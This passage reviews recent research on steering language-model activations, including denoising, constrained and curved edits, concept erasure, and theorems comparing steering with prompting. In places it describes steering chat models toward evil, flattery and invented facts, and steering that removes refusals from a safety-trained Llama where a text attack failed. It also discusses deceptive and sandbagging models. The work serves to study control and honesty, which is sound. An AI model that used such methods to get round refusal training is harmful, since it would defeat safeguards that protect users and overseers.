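Luo and colleagues tested GLP on three kinds of steering. For feature steering, they took 500 randomly chosen directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, each with a short description of what it seems to represent, and steered Llama 8B along each one while it answered five ordinary requests. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the described concept and for fluency. At the same level of fluency, answers scored higher on the concept with GLP. For a feature representing terms related to scientific testing methods, ordinary steering made the model repeat "the determination of the method for", while the corrected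 version wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. Luo and colleagues infer that steering along a correct feature direction sometimes fails because the edit moves activations outside the natural region.

Llama 8B continued 1,000 neutral openings while a difference-in-means vector steered it toward positive or negative text. GLP improved the tradeoff between sentiment and fluency in both directions. In one comparison at equal fluency, the steering vector was 1.2 times as long as an average activation without correction and 1.6 times as long with it. After the opening "as a young child," the uncorrected model repeated "I was a very good student" three times, while the corrected model described a fascination with a story about a little girl. Another corrected continuation, about a government plan for a 1,000-kilometer railway line, was readable but hardly positive. Without correction,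 the plan was to build a new 1 followed by a long string of zeros.

The third test is closest to the behavior developers worry about. The team steered the chat version of Llama 8B toward three traits: being evil, flattering the user and inventing facts. For each trait, the model answered 20 questions ten times, and a judge scored the answers for trait and fluency from 0 to 100. GLP gave higher trait scores at the same fluency for all three. For the evil trait, at a matched fluency of 34, the edit corrected by GLP could use a coefficient of 3.0, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary edit, and it scored higher on the trait. Asked about privacy, the corrected model described itself as "watching and listening to the screams of despair". But a fluency of 34 is poor, and both versions wrote broken sentences. At that setting GLP makes badly damaged text more evil, which is a weaker result than producing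 a convincing evil character.

Denoising helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Weaker edits do less damage that needs repair, and denoising has drawbacks too. It would therefore do little for a developer who wants a slightly more cheerful chatbot, but more for one trying to overcome a strong disposition in the model.

Steering also improved with better priors. Luo and colleagues trained GLPs with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters on Llama 1B, and found that the gap between the training loss and its estimated floor halved with each 60-fold increase in compute. Scores for positive sentiment rose as this gap shrank. If the correction only weakened edits, there would be no obvious reason for a more accurate model of natural activations to improve steering.

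The persona test used a GLP trained on activations from the base model, the version of Llama before chat training, as it processed web text. The correction therefore pulled the chat model toward activations that were natural for a different version of the model doing a different task. The GLP still transferred fairly well. Running unedited activations through it raised the chat model's loss by 0.086, compared with 0.051 for the base model. But some of the gain on "evil" could come from moving the chat model back toward its base version, which had no chat training to discourage such text. A GLP trained on the chat model's own conversations would help test this possibility.

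### Setting the strength for each input

In-Distribution Steering, the method of Vogels and colleagues, prevents damage by choosing a separate coefficient λ for every token and layer. It uses the largest λ that keeps the edited activation within the 95th-percentile distance for activations collected on prompts where the model already shows the behavior. This limit defines an ellipsoid (a stretched ball), and increasing λ moves the activation in a straight line along the steering vector. If the line passes through the ellipsoid, the method moves the activation to the far boundary. If the line misses, the method stops at the point of closest approach. Both cases reduce to a quadratic equation, which is fast to solve.

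The team tested In-Distribution Steering on six chat models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and it turns negative if steering spoils more answers than it fixes. On three tasks with free-form answers, In-Distribution Steering averaged about 0.55, while ordinary steering with a coefficient of 1 averaged 0.32. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, was slightly worse than that of ordinary steering (4.7 against 4.3). MERA, which also adapts the steering strength but doesn't check whether activations remain natural, averaged 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7. On the refusal task with Llama-3.1-8B, MERA's perplexity reached 27.5.

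Much of the advantage over ordinary steering may come from using larger coefficients. On Gemma-2-2B, the constrained method's average coefficient was 1.5 to 4 times that of ordinary steering, which was tested at only two strengths. On the refusal task for that model, a fixed coefficient of 1 did just as well (0.93 against 0.92) and gave more fluent text. The constraint improves control here mainly by showing how strongly each input can be steered, so the developer doesn't have to find one strength that suits every prompt.

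When Vogels and colleagues loosened the distance threshold on Gemma-2-2B, steering worked slightly better, so the 95th percentile was a bit too strict. The constraint also measures distance only within the principal components that explain 40 percent of the variance, so an edit can satisfy it and still be far outside the natural range in the remaining directions.

### Bending the path with kernel PCA

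*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) restricts the direction of the edit and lets the user choose its size. The method uses kernel PCA, which maps each activation into a new space whose coordinates are curved functions of the original numbers, in this case polynomials of degree two or three. In that space, it averages the activations with the behavior and those without it, then moves in a straight line from one average toward the other. The line becomes a curve when mapped back to the original space. Because kernel PCA captures only part of an activation, the method computes the remainder before steering and adds it back afterwards. This preserves details of the prompt, but the method never corrects the remainder.

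In artificial data on curved surfaces, the method stayed about three times closer to the local surface than linear steering when curvature was high, and performed similarly when it was low. The results in language models were less consistent. The table shows how much each method increased the probability of the behavior in multiple-choice questions (in percentage points) and the trait score in free text (out of 100).

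| | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| *Free text* | | | | |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
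| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball beat linear steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight in free text, with one tie. It did worst on rudeness in Llama, where linear steering had more than three times the effect. Raval and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers involve more dimensions of information, which changes the shape of the region. Their comparison scores only the strength of the trait, so the rude answers from linear steering may have been less fluent. Even so, the curved path sometimes weakens control considerably, and it does so in free text, where a developer would want the model to stay honest.

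### Removing a concept without damaging others

The clearest evidence that constraining edits can improve control comes from concept erasure, which removes information about a concept, such as a person's gender, from an activation while preserving everything else. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis: of two edits with the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays on the natural manifold should do less damage to other concepts.

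To erase a concept, MANCE trains a small classifier to detect it, then finds the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. An unconstrained method would move the activation in that direction. MANCE keeps only the part of it that lies along the directions in which nearby natural activations vary, which it finds by running PCA on the activation's nearest neighbors. It gives the most weight to the directions with the most variation. Each step covers at most a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors. The process repeats many times, with a new classifier trained every eight rounds to detect information the last one missed.

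Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine used text, covering 13 language models and three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), and the other 80 used images of faces. For each concept they erased, they chose another to preserve, such as a person's profession when erasing gender. They measured how well a new classifier could still detect the erased concept when accuracy on the preserved one had fallen by no more than a fixed amount.

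With a limit of 5 percentage points, the best version of MANCE left the new classifier no better than guessing on average and stayed within the limit in 38 of the 39 text settings. A version without the manifold constraint left the classifier 10 points better than guessing and stayed within the limit in only 32 settings. That version also used one global step size instead of a separate one for each activation, so some of the difference may come from the step sizes rather than the projection.

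These results support the hypothesis for erasure, but they transfer poorly to rare behavior. Erasing gender makes an activation less distinctive, so the target should lie among ordinary activations. Making a deceptive model honest, however, may require moving its activations to a region with few or no natural ones. Avitan and colleagues expect their argument to apply to steering, but they tested only what classifiers could detect in activations, not what models wrote. They also note that their estimate of the manifold gets worse where natural activations are sparse, which is where the activations for rare behavior are likely to lie. MANCE also favors common kinds of change, because it gives less weight to directions with little variation.

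### Keeping only the length natural

A much simpler constraint preserves an activation's length, or norm, and changes only its direction. This would keep edits natural if all natural activations were about the same distance from zero and the concept depended only on direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested both assumptions on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

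The assumption about direction held up well. Classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did almost as well when every activation had the same length as when lengths differed, and barely better than chance when given only the length. But the activations fit a sphere poorly. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, lengths typically varied by 10 to 15 percent around their average, and in Gemma models they varied much more. Lengths were most uniform after the final layer.

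To separate the two properties, the researchers wrote the steered activation as

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u)

where r is the original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the part of the activation at right angles to s. The number γ sets how closely the result points toward the concept, and β scales its length. Setting β = 1 keeps the natural length exactly.

At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that a larger β preserves more of the original activation. If that activation has almost no component along s, the rest of the activation starts with length r. It shrinks to 0.71r with β = 1, but only to 0.86r with β = 1.2. Ordinary steering, which adds a vector, would leave it at r and make the whole activation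 40 percent longer. Aparin and Gaintseva offer a similar explanation, that a fixed length leaves less capacity for the context.

Preserving a natural-looking property can therefore reduce fluency if it removes information about the prompt. This is a problem for the spherical constraint in particular, and is weaker evidence about the natural region as a whole. Where activation lengths vary by 10 to 15 percent, an activation 20 percent longer than average is unusual but well within the range the model produces on ordinary text.

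### Fluent steering without a constraint

In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) question whether strong steering needs an explicit constraint. Their method, FLAS, trains a network to move an activation in several small steps, given a written description of the desired concept. The training objective is to make the language model predict example answers that show the concept, with no reward for keeping activations natural.

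On AxBench, a steering benchmark, the overall score, from 0 to 2, combines scores for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, FLAS scored 1.015 for concepts it had not seen in training, while prompting the model for the concept scored 0.762. On Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091. As steering strength increased on the larger model, difference-in-means steering and two other methods collapsed, while FLAS's concept score kept rising and its output stayed fluent. On the smaller model, however, FLAS's fluency score fell to 0.85 out of 2 at twice the greatest strength used in training.

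This suggests that a manifold constraint is one way to get fluent steering, but not the only way. Much of the usual damage may come from pushing every token in the same direction in a single step. The moves that FLAS learned for different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical directions, and its paths were curved. Jin and colleagues did not measure whether the final activations were natural. Training on fluent answers may have led FLAS back to the natural region without an explicit constraint, in which case the result would support the constraint.

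### Whether correction pulls rare behavior back

The main objection to these methods is that a model of natural activations mainly represents common ones. If a deceptive model is rarely honest, correcting its activations toward typical ones might turn an honest state back into a deceptive one. The text would then become fluent because the correction had undone the edit.

Luo and colleagues' persona results are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Chat models are rarely evil by default, but denoising raised the trait scores at equal fluency instead of restoring the models' usual helpfulness. However, evil, flattery and invented facts are all common in web text, even though the chat model rarely produces them. GLP's training data therefore probably included many activations for each trait, which makes the result less reassuring.

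The quality checks on GLP also don't show whether it covers rare natural activations. The Fréchet distance depends on the mean and covariance of the activations. A group that makes up one millionth of the data hardly affects either, so GLP could leave it out completely and score almost as well.

A rare behavior might survive denoising if it has its own small cluster of activations, away from the common ones. Rarity can still be a problem, since the table of surviving pushes shows that a push along a direction with little natural variation mostly disappears. Suppose that there is one rare cluster and one common cluster, both very tight, that steering lands exactly on the rare one, and that t_start is 0.5. If one natural activation in a thousand belongs to the rare cluster, a perfect denoiser will usually return the edited activation there as long as the clusters are a little over 3 units apart,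 where one unit is the spread of the noise in each coordinate. For one in a million, the distance needed is only about 5 units. Two clusters that differ by 0.1 units in each of 4,096 coordinates are 6.4 units apart.

On this account, whether a behavior is rare in the training data matters much less than whether it is absent. A billion training activations would include about a thousand from a behavior that accounts for one in a million, perhaps enough for GLP to learn it. If the data included none, there would be no cluster for the edit to return to, and denoising would move it toward some other natural state.

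In practice, diffusion models do worse than this ideal. *DCR* (2026) reports that trained image and video generators drift toward frequent patterns even when the prompt describes a rare but valid combination. The comparison with GLP is imperfect, because image generators usually start from pure noise, while GLP starts from an edit that is only half noise.

One remedy is to make the correction depend on the wanted behavior. In-Distribution Steering does this by measuring distance from activations that show the behavior, however rare they are overall. *UniSteer* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a generative model on activations paired with text conditions. Given a condition such as "answers honestly", such a model would compare an edit only with honest activations, so the correction would no longer penalize them for being rare elsewhere. Both approaches still need examples of the behavior.

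## The case that steering gets its reach by leaving natural activations

Mishra and colleagues argue that steering is powerful because it moves activations out of their natural range. They compare it to a brain implant that moves a muscle without the usual signals from the brain. Researchers who correct steered activations instead regard leaving the natural range as damage.

They support this view with a proof that steered activations almost surely match those of no prompt, and with experiments on three small models.

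### Why different prompts give different activations

The proof extends an earlier result. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different activations at their last tokens. Write r(s; Θ) for the last-token activation that prompt s produces in a model with parameters Θ. The squared distance between the activations for two prompts is

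h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

which is zero only if the activations coincide.

A transformer uses smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and division by positive numbers, so h is a real-analytic function of Θ, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume. For example, θ₁ − θ₂ is zero along a line in the plane, and a point drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on that line. The function max(0, θ) is not analytic, and it is zero for every negative θ without being zero everywhere. The proof would therefore fail for arbitrary networks, but Nikolaou and colleagues checked that the components of modern language models are real-analytic.

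To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, switching off every layer leaves only the vectors the model assigns to those tokens at the start, and these can differ. If the prompts differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Training starts from random parameters, which almost surely lie outside the set where the two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that the parameters almost surely stay outside that set after a finite number of gradient descent steps. When they compared 100,000 real prompts in pairs, about five billion comparisons, they found no collisions.

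### Extending the proof to steering

In Mishra and colleagues' notation, F computes an activation from the earlier activations and the current token. Steering adds the same vector at every position:

r̃_i = F(r̃_<i, s_i; Θ) + λv

Let r′_k be the unedited activation at position k of some other prompt. The question is whether the collision function

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′_k − r̃_i‖²

can be zero.

Suppose the steering vector v is random. The function g is analytic in Θ and v jointly. When v = 0 there is no steering, so g reduces to h, which is not zero everywhere. The zero set of g therefore has measure zero, and a random vector lands in it with probability zero. Because the number of prompts is finite, the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

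Researchers calculate a difference-in-means vector from the model's own activations instead of drawing it at random, so it changes with Θ and the proof can no longer set v to zero separately. But v is now an average of analytic functions and is therefore analytic, so it is enough to find parameters that make g positive. When i and k are different positions, Mishra and colleagues do this by switching off all the layers and setting the token vectors to zero, so that an activation depends only on its position. Then g is zero only if every positive example is exactly k tokens long and every negative example is exactly i tokens long. Examples in real sets vary in length, so g is positive for these parameters and its zero set again has measure zero.

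The theorem requires at least two positive and two negative examples because, with one of each and λ = 1, adding v to the negative example's activation would give exactly the positive example's activation.

Someone could also deliberately choose a vector that forces a match at one position, by subtracting the prompt's unsteered activation from the activation they want to match. But steering adds the same vector at the next position, where the result almost surely differs from the activation it would need to match. Matching a whole sequence would require a coincidence of probability zero at each additional token.

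All three versions concern steering with a fixed vector. If a researcher instead replaced every activation with the one recorded from another prompt, the model would be in exactly the state that prompt produces.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An activation made of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some prompts of that length must share an activation. "Almost surely" is therefore a statement about an idealized model, although this count doesn't show that any prompt produces a given steered activation. In experiments, Mishra and colleagues got similar results with a copy of Llama rounded to 4-bit numbers.

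### Searching for a matching prompt

The experiments used chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One steering vector suppressed refusal of harmful requests and another produced an evil persona. The team tested each on ten prompts.

They first tried to work backward from activations to text with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so SipIt can try every token in the vocabulary at position one, keep the one whose activation matches, and go on to position two. With a vocabulary of V tokens, recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials instead of V^T. Nikolaou and colleagues used SipIt to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average.

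SipIt also recovered Mishra and colleagues' prompts from natural activations in all three models. It failed at the first token every time when given steered activations. The first position is a strict test for steering, because it has only one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary.

The researchers then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position, however far away it was. It usually returned the original prompt exactly, and otherwise returned one that differed at a few positions. The nearest prompt stayed close to the original even when λ was high. When the researchers ran the reconstructed prompts without steering, the models gave their ordinary answers. Mishra and colleagues take these results as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

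There is a simpler explanation. Let h now stand for the original activation and h′ for the activation that a different token would have produced. The steered activation, h + λv, is nearer to h′ than to h only if

λ v · (h′ − h) > ½‖h′ − h‖²

The steering vector therefore has to point toward the other token. A vector for refusal or evil represents a general disposition, so it is probably close to perpendicular to most differences between individual tokens. If so, the original token stays nearest even under strong steering, as it would with almost any edit that isn't aimed at a particular word. The reconstruction shows that steering doesn't work by making one prompt's activations look like those of another prompt of the same length, but it is little evidence of how unnatural the edit is.

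### Steering compared with demonstrations

SipIt considers only prompts of the original length. To test longer prompts, the team put up to 64 demonstrations before the request, each pairing another request with a steered model's answer. They then measured the distance between the unedited model's and the steered model's activations on the request and a steered answer.

The distance from the steered activations was smallest with no demonstrations. In Llama, it grew with the number of demonstrations, even though the model refused much less often with 32 or 64 of them. This suggests that demonstrations and steering achieve a similar result by different means. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance also never fell, but it rose only slightly.

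The measure of behavior is rough. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrases from a list. One sample answer after 64 demonstrations avoided those phrases by responding to a different, harmless request.

The distances are also hard to interpret, because any long prefix moves activations for reasons unrelated to refusal. Suppose steering moves an activation by 4 units along v. Demonstrations might move it by the same 4 units along v, plus 6 units in other directions that reflect the subject and style of the examples. The distance from the steered activation would then rise from 4 to 6, even though the demonstrations fully reproduced the steering. Measuring movement along v separately would distinguish this case from one in which demonstrations work without moving activations along v. Equally long prefixes of unrelated text would be another useful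 control.

### Almost every edit leaves the reachable set

Even if the proof is sound, it gives no reason to prefer unconstrained steering. The prompt-reachable set consists of separate points, so almost every point on Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday spline lies outside it. An edit repaired by GLP should also fall outside it, because the repair begins by adding continuous random noise. If steering got its power from leaving this set, manifold steering and denoised steering would have that power too.

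The gaps between reachable activations exist because text is discrete. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that nearly every output of a transformer becomes reachable if someone can feed it any vectors in place of token vectors.

Their argument for a single layer is short. Modern layers have the form

g(x) = f(Norm(x)) + x

An input x produces a chosen output y if x = y − f(Norm(x)). Normalization keeps Norm(x) within a fixed size, so f(Norm(x)) is bounded and the right-hand side maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind maps at least one point to itself, and that point is the required x. Every output therefore has an input that produces it, and this remains true when layers are stacked. As a demonstration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from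 a newspaper article published years after the model was trained.

Mishra and colleagues trained up to 15 continuous vectors to place before a prompt, but failed to reproduce the steered text. This is compatible with Jiang and Haghtalab's result, because Jiang and Haghtalab control the input at every position, while a prefix leaves the prompt's own tokens fixed.

### How close steering comes to prompting

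The theorem rules out exact matches between steered and natural activations but leaves open how close they can be. Closeness matters more to a developer, because two activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place will almost always lead to the same text.

Ordinary steering turns out not to be very close. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the change that steering makes to activations with the change that an instruction in the prompt makes:

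relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 0 is an exact match, and an error of 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. Steering Llama-3.2-3B toward flattery at a single layer raised the error above 1 at that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. The edit is unlike prompting at first, and later layers partly reduce the mismatch.

One reason for the mismatch is that an instruction changes some tokens' activations a great deal and others hardly at all, while a fixed vector moves them all equally. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation A:

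A′ = A + α · max(0, w · A + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly each token needs steering. They trained z, w and b at every layer to reproduce the activations that successful prompts had caused. Mishra and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover edits whose strength varies from token to token, and the steered activations may not exactly match those from any prompt. But from layer 10 onward, they were closer to the prompted activations than the activations from a paraphrase of the instruction were.

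This closeness coincided with better control. The table gives average scores out of 100 for evil, flattery and invented facts, with steered and prompted text matched for fluency.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
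| Trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

If steering were powerful because it differs from prompting, making it more like prompting should have weakened it. On these traits the opposite happened.

Imitation did worse on formatting instructions. Phi-3-mini followed 29 percent of instructions when single-layer steering imitated prompted activations, and 63 percent when steering was trained only to make the right answers more probable. Heyman and Vandeputte think that some instructions change activations in ways that one direction cannot reproduce. In such cases, letting steering depart from prompted activations helps.

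Prompting may be a kind of steering. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave language and vision-language models the same stories or images under two different instructions, such as naming the topic and naming the emotion. They looked for the simplest rule that would convert the activations under one instruction into those under the other. Adding a single fixed vector, as ordinary steering does, explained the largest share of the change. Applying this rule inside the model moved its answers toward those of the new instruction. An affine rule, which can also stretch, rotate and mix directions, nearly recovered the new arrangement of the activations. They tested only instructions, so their results don't show whether demonstrations work the same way.

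Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, identify a case where steering and prompting match exactly. An attention head averages vectors, called values, from the tokens it reads, weighting each by the attention its token gets. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and a token added to the prompt would have weight 3. The average is the same if, instead of adding the new token, we edit the existing one to have weight 4 and a value made of one quarter its original value and three quarters the new token's. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under a mild condition on the head, some steering vector can make this edit. The match holds for one head with all the other activations fixed, and they don't claim it for a whole model. It also becomes harder to maintain as the prompt gets longer. The result is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the steered activations themselves,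 not what a single head computes from them.

### Different activations, same behavior

Mishra and colleagues sometimes claim more than their theorem proves, as when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." The theorem is about activations, and different activations can produce the same behavior. In one of their own tests, they got an unsteered Llama to reproduce a steered answer word for word, and its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones.

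Braun found something similar when he built steering vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. If several directions inside a model lead to one behavior, a prompt that can't move the model's activations along one of them might still produce the behavior.

The theorem does support the narrower conclusion that Mishra and colleagues draw for safety testing, that successful steering is not by itself evidence that a prompt could do the same. Their clearest example is a version of Llama-3-8B with extra safety training. It refused all of 572 harmful requests, both as written and under a simple text-based attack, but steering removed the refusal for 91 percent of them. Because only one kind of attack was tested, however, the result falls well short of showing that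 no prompt would work.

Zhu and Zhu report a milder case. Language models tend to put the final answer to a math problem in a box. Prompting worked well for getting them to use the box, but steering worked better for getting them to write the answer plainly. Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting is weaker when it goes against a model's habits. This advantage of steering would matter for a model that habitually deceives, but it could come from pushing the model harder, without putting it in states it couldn't otherwise reach.

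### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow and colleagues offer a rival account in which steering and prompting change the same thing. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept c, such as "I am answering as a narcissist", against the alternative c′. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a prompt x are

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior, the model's leaning before it sees any examples. The second is the evidence from the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering changes the prior and that demonstrations add evidence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

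log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the original log prior odds, m is the steering coefficient and a is the effect of each unit of steering. N is the number of demonstrations, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each new one count for less than the last. The S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the log odds into a probability.

Suppose that b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the log odds are 2m − 6 + √N. The probability of answering in character is then:

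| Demonstrations | No steering | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

In this example, steering with m = 2 has the same effect as 16 demonstrations. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This is 36 without steering, 16 with m = 1 and 4 with m = 2. Near such a threshold, a small change in steering or context can switch the model's behavior abruptly.

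To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about five personas, with up to 128 demonstrations and a range of steering strengths. They fitted the four constants on some of the strengths and predicted the model's behavior at the rest. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98, and the predicted thresholds with the observed ones at 0.97. A sentiment task with swapped labels gave similar results.

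The formula fits impressively well for one so simple, but the experiments used personas that demonstrations should bring out almost completely. That choice nearly guarantees that steering and prompting will be interchangeable, so the results don't show what happens when demonstrations fail. The experiments also measure only a yes-or-no answer, averaged over many questions, so two models could match on every average and still write quite different essays. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the formula fails for strong steering because the edits move activations outside the region where the belief is defined. Any behavior that only unnatural activations can produce would most likely appear outside that region too.

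Vectors calculated from prompts with several demonstrations had a weaker effect than vectors of the same length calculated from single questions. This result fits the account less well, and Bigelow and colleagues have no explanation for it.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Mishra and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to the belief account. They argue that if no prompt can reproduce a steered activation, then steering and demonstrations are not equivalent mechanisms. But Bigelow and colleagues' formula doesn't require the activations to match, because the belief in their model depends on how far an activation extends along one direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two activations can differ in the other 4,095 and still give the same belief. Steering and demonstrations can therefore reach different points with equal belief, as in the example where demonstrations moved an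 activation 4 units along v and 6 units sideways.

The disagreement is about whether those other dimensions let steering control behavior that prompting can't. The belief account predicts that they don't, at least at moderate strengths. In its formula, the log odds keep rising with N as long as γ is positive, so enough demonstrations should eventually produce any behavior that moderate steering can. If steering fluently produced a behavior whose probability stayed flat through thousands of varied demonstrations, that would be strong evidence for Mishra and colleagues' view. The model with extra safety training is a good place to look for such a behavior, since steering worked on it where a text-based attack had failed.

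## The view that the limit lies in the data used to fit the manifold

Arguments about whether steering should stay in the natural range tend to treat that range as a fixed property of the model. But every method that enforces it works from a sample of activations that somebody collected, and another sample would have given another range. An intermediate view starts from this observation:

1. A constraint learned from data rules out activations that are rare in that data.
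2. The researcher decides what goes into the data, including the prompts, the instructions and the token positions.
3. A behavior that is rare in ordinary use may be common on prompts chosen to bring it out, and the researcher can add activations from those prompts.
4. If no prompt brings out the behavior on some topic, the researcher can combine parts that occur separately, such as honesty on another topic and this topic without honesty, provided the parts combine in the same way everywhere.
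5. The limit on what an on-manifold edit can do therefore comes from the fitting data and the assumptions of the fit. The constraint as such adds no further limit.

No single publication defends the whole argument, and its conclusion is an inference from several papers. Wurgaft and colleagues supply the premise about rarity by treating regions where natural activations are sparse as off the manifold. *UniSteer* gives the researcher a choice of distribution, because its generative model learns a separate distribution of activations for each written condition. Bigelow and colleagues use personas to show that prompts can bring out behavior that does not appear in ordinary use. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory behind combining parts but does not discuss steering. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) points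 to the argument's main weakness, which is that a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, provides no honest activations to fit.

### The same edit judged against two sets of data

Suppose that one direction in activation space tracks honesty. A deceptive model's activations along it center on −2 in deployment and on +2 when prompts make the model honest, with a variance of 1 around each center. If an edit moves an activation to +2, does the result count as natural?

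If the researcher fits a normal distribution to deployment activations alone, the density at +2 is

p(2) = (1/√(2π)) e^(−4²/2) ≈ 0.00013

If 10 percent of the data comes from honest contexts, it is

p(2) = 0.9 × 0.00013 + 0.1 × 0.399 ≈ 0.04

which is some 300 times higher. A rule that accepts the densest 95 percent of the data has its cutoff at about 0.058 with deployment data alone and about 0.03 with the mixture. The edit therefore fails against one set of data and passes against the other, although neither the model nor the edit has changed.

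A very small amount of honest data would not be enough. When honest contexts make up 1 percent of the data, the density at +2 is 30 times its original value, but the rule still rejects the edit because it discards the rarest 5 percent of the data, which includes all the honest contexts. In this example, the minimum share needed is between 4 and 5 percent. The form of the fit also matters, because if the researcher measures distance from one overall average, as In-Distribution Steering does, the edit lands almost exactly on the 95th percentile even with 10 percent honest data.

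Real fits also depend on the text used to make them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studied a different problem, converting one model's activations into another's. It fitted the conversion on neutral text, where the conversion explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation in new samples. On texts about the concepts under study, it explained only 13 to 47 percent. The bent sheet that Wurgaft and colleagues found in their grid task also gets some of its shape from the sample, because a random walk visits the inner squares more often than the outer ones. The prior in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* was fitted to web text, and would presumably accept somewhat different edits if it had been fitted to conversations.

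One objection to this view is that if the researcher may add any data, the constraint could end up ruling nothing out. Activations from garbled text would make garbled states count as natural, so steering into them would satisfy the constraint but ruin the output. The constraint is meant to keep activations in the region that later layers can process, and training has already determined that region. Choosing the data well can make the fitted manifold describe the region more accurately, but can't enlarge it.

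When the unedited model writes fluent text in honest contexts, its later layers can evidently handle the activations. There is no such evidence for combined states that no prompt has produced. Even if a researcher defines such a state as natural, only a test can show whether the model can handle it.

### Which activations to collect

The best evidence that the choice of data matters concerns the steering vector, not the constraint. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the activations used to compute the vector. They kept the same methods for computing it, the same form of edit, and the same search over layers and strengths. They steered three chat models toward 20 targets in four families: mentioning something such as coffee, adopting a style such as heavy use of emoji, refusing, and giving wrong but readable answers. A judge model counted an answer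 as a success only if it showed the target and was normal text.

The source text for the emoji target was an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text plus an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. The team used either the last token's activation or the average activation over all tokens. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Source text | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
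|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | Last | 34 | 51 | 59 | 48 |
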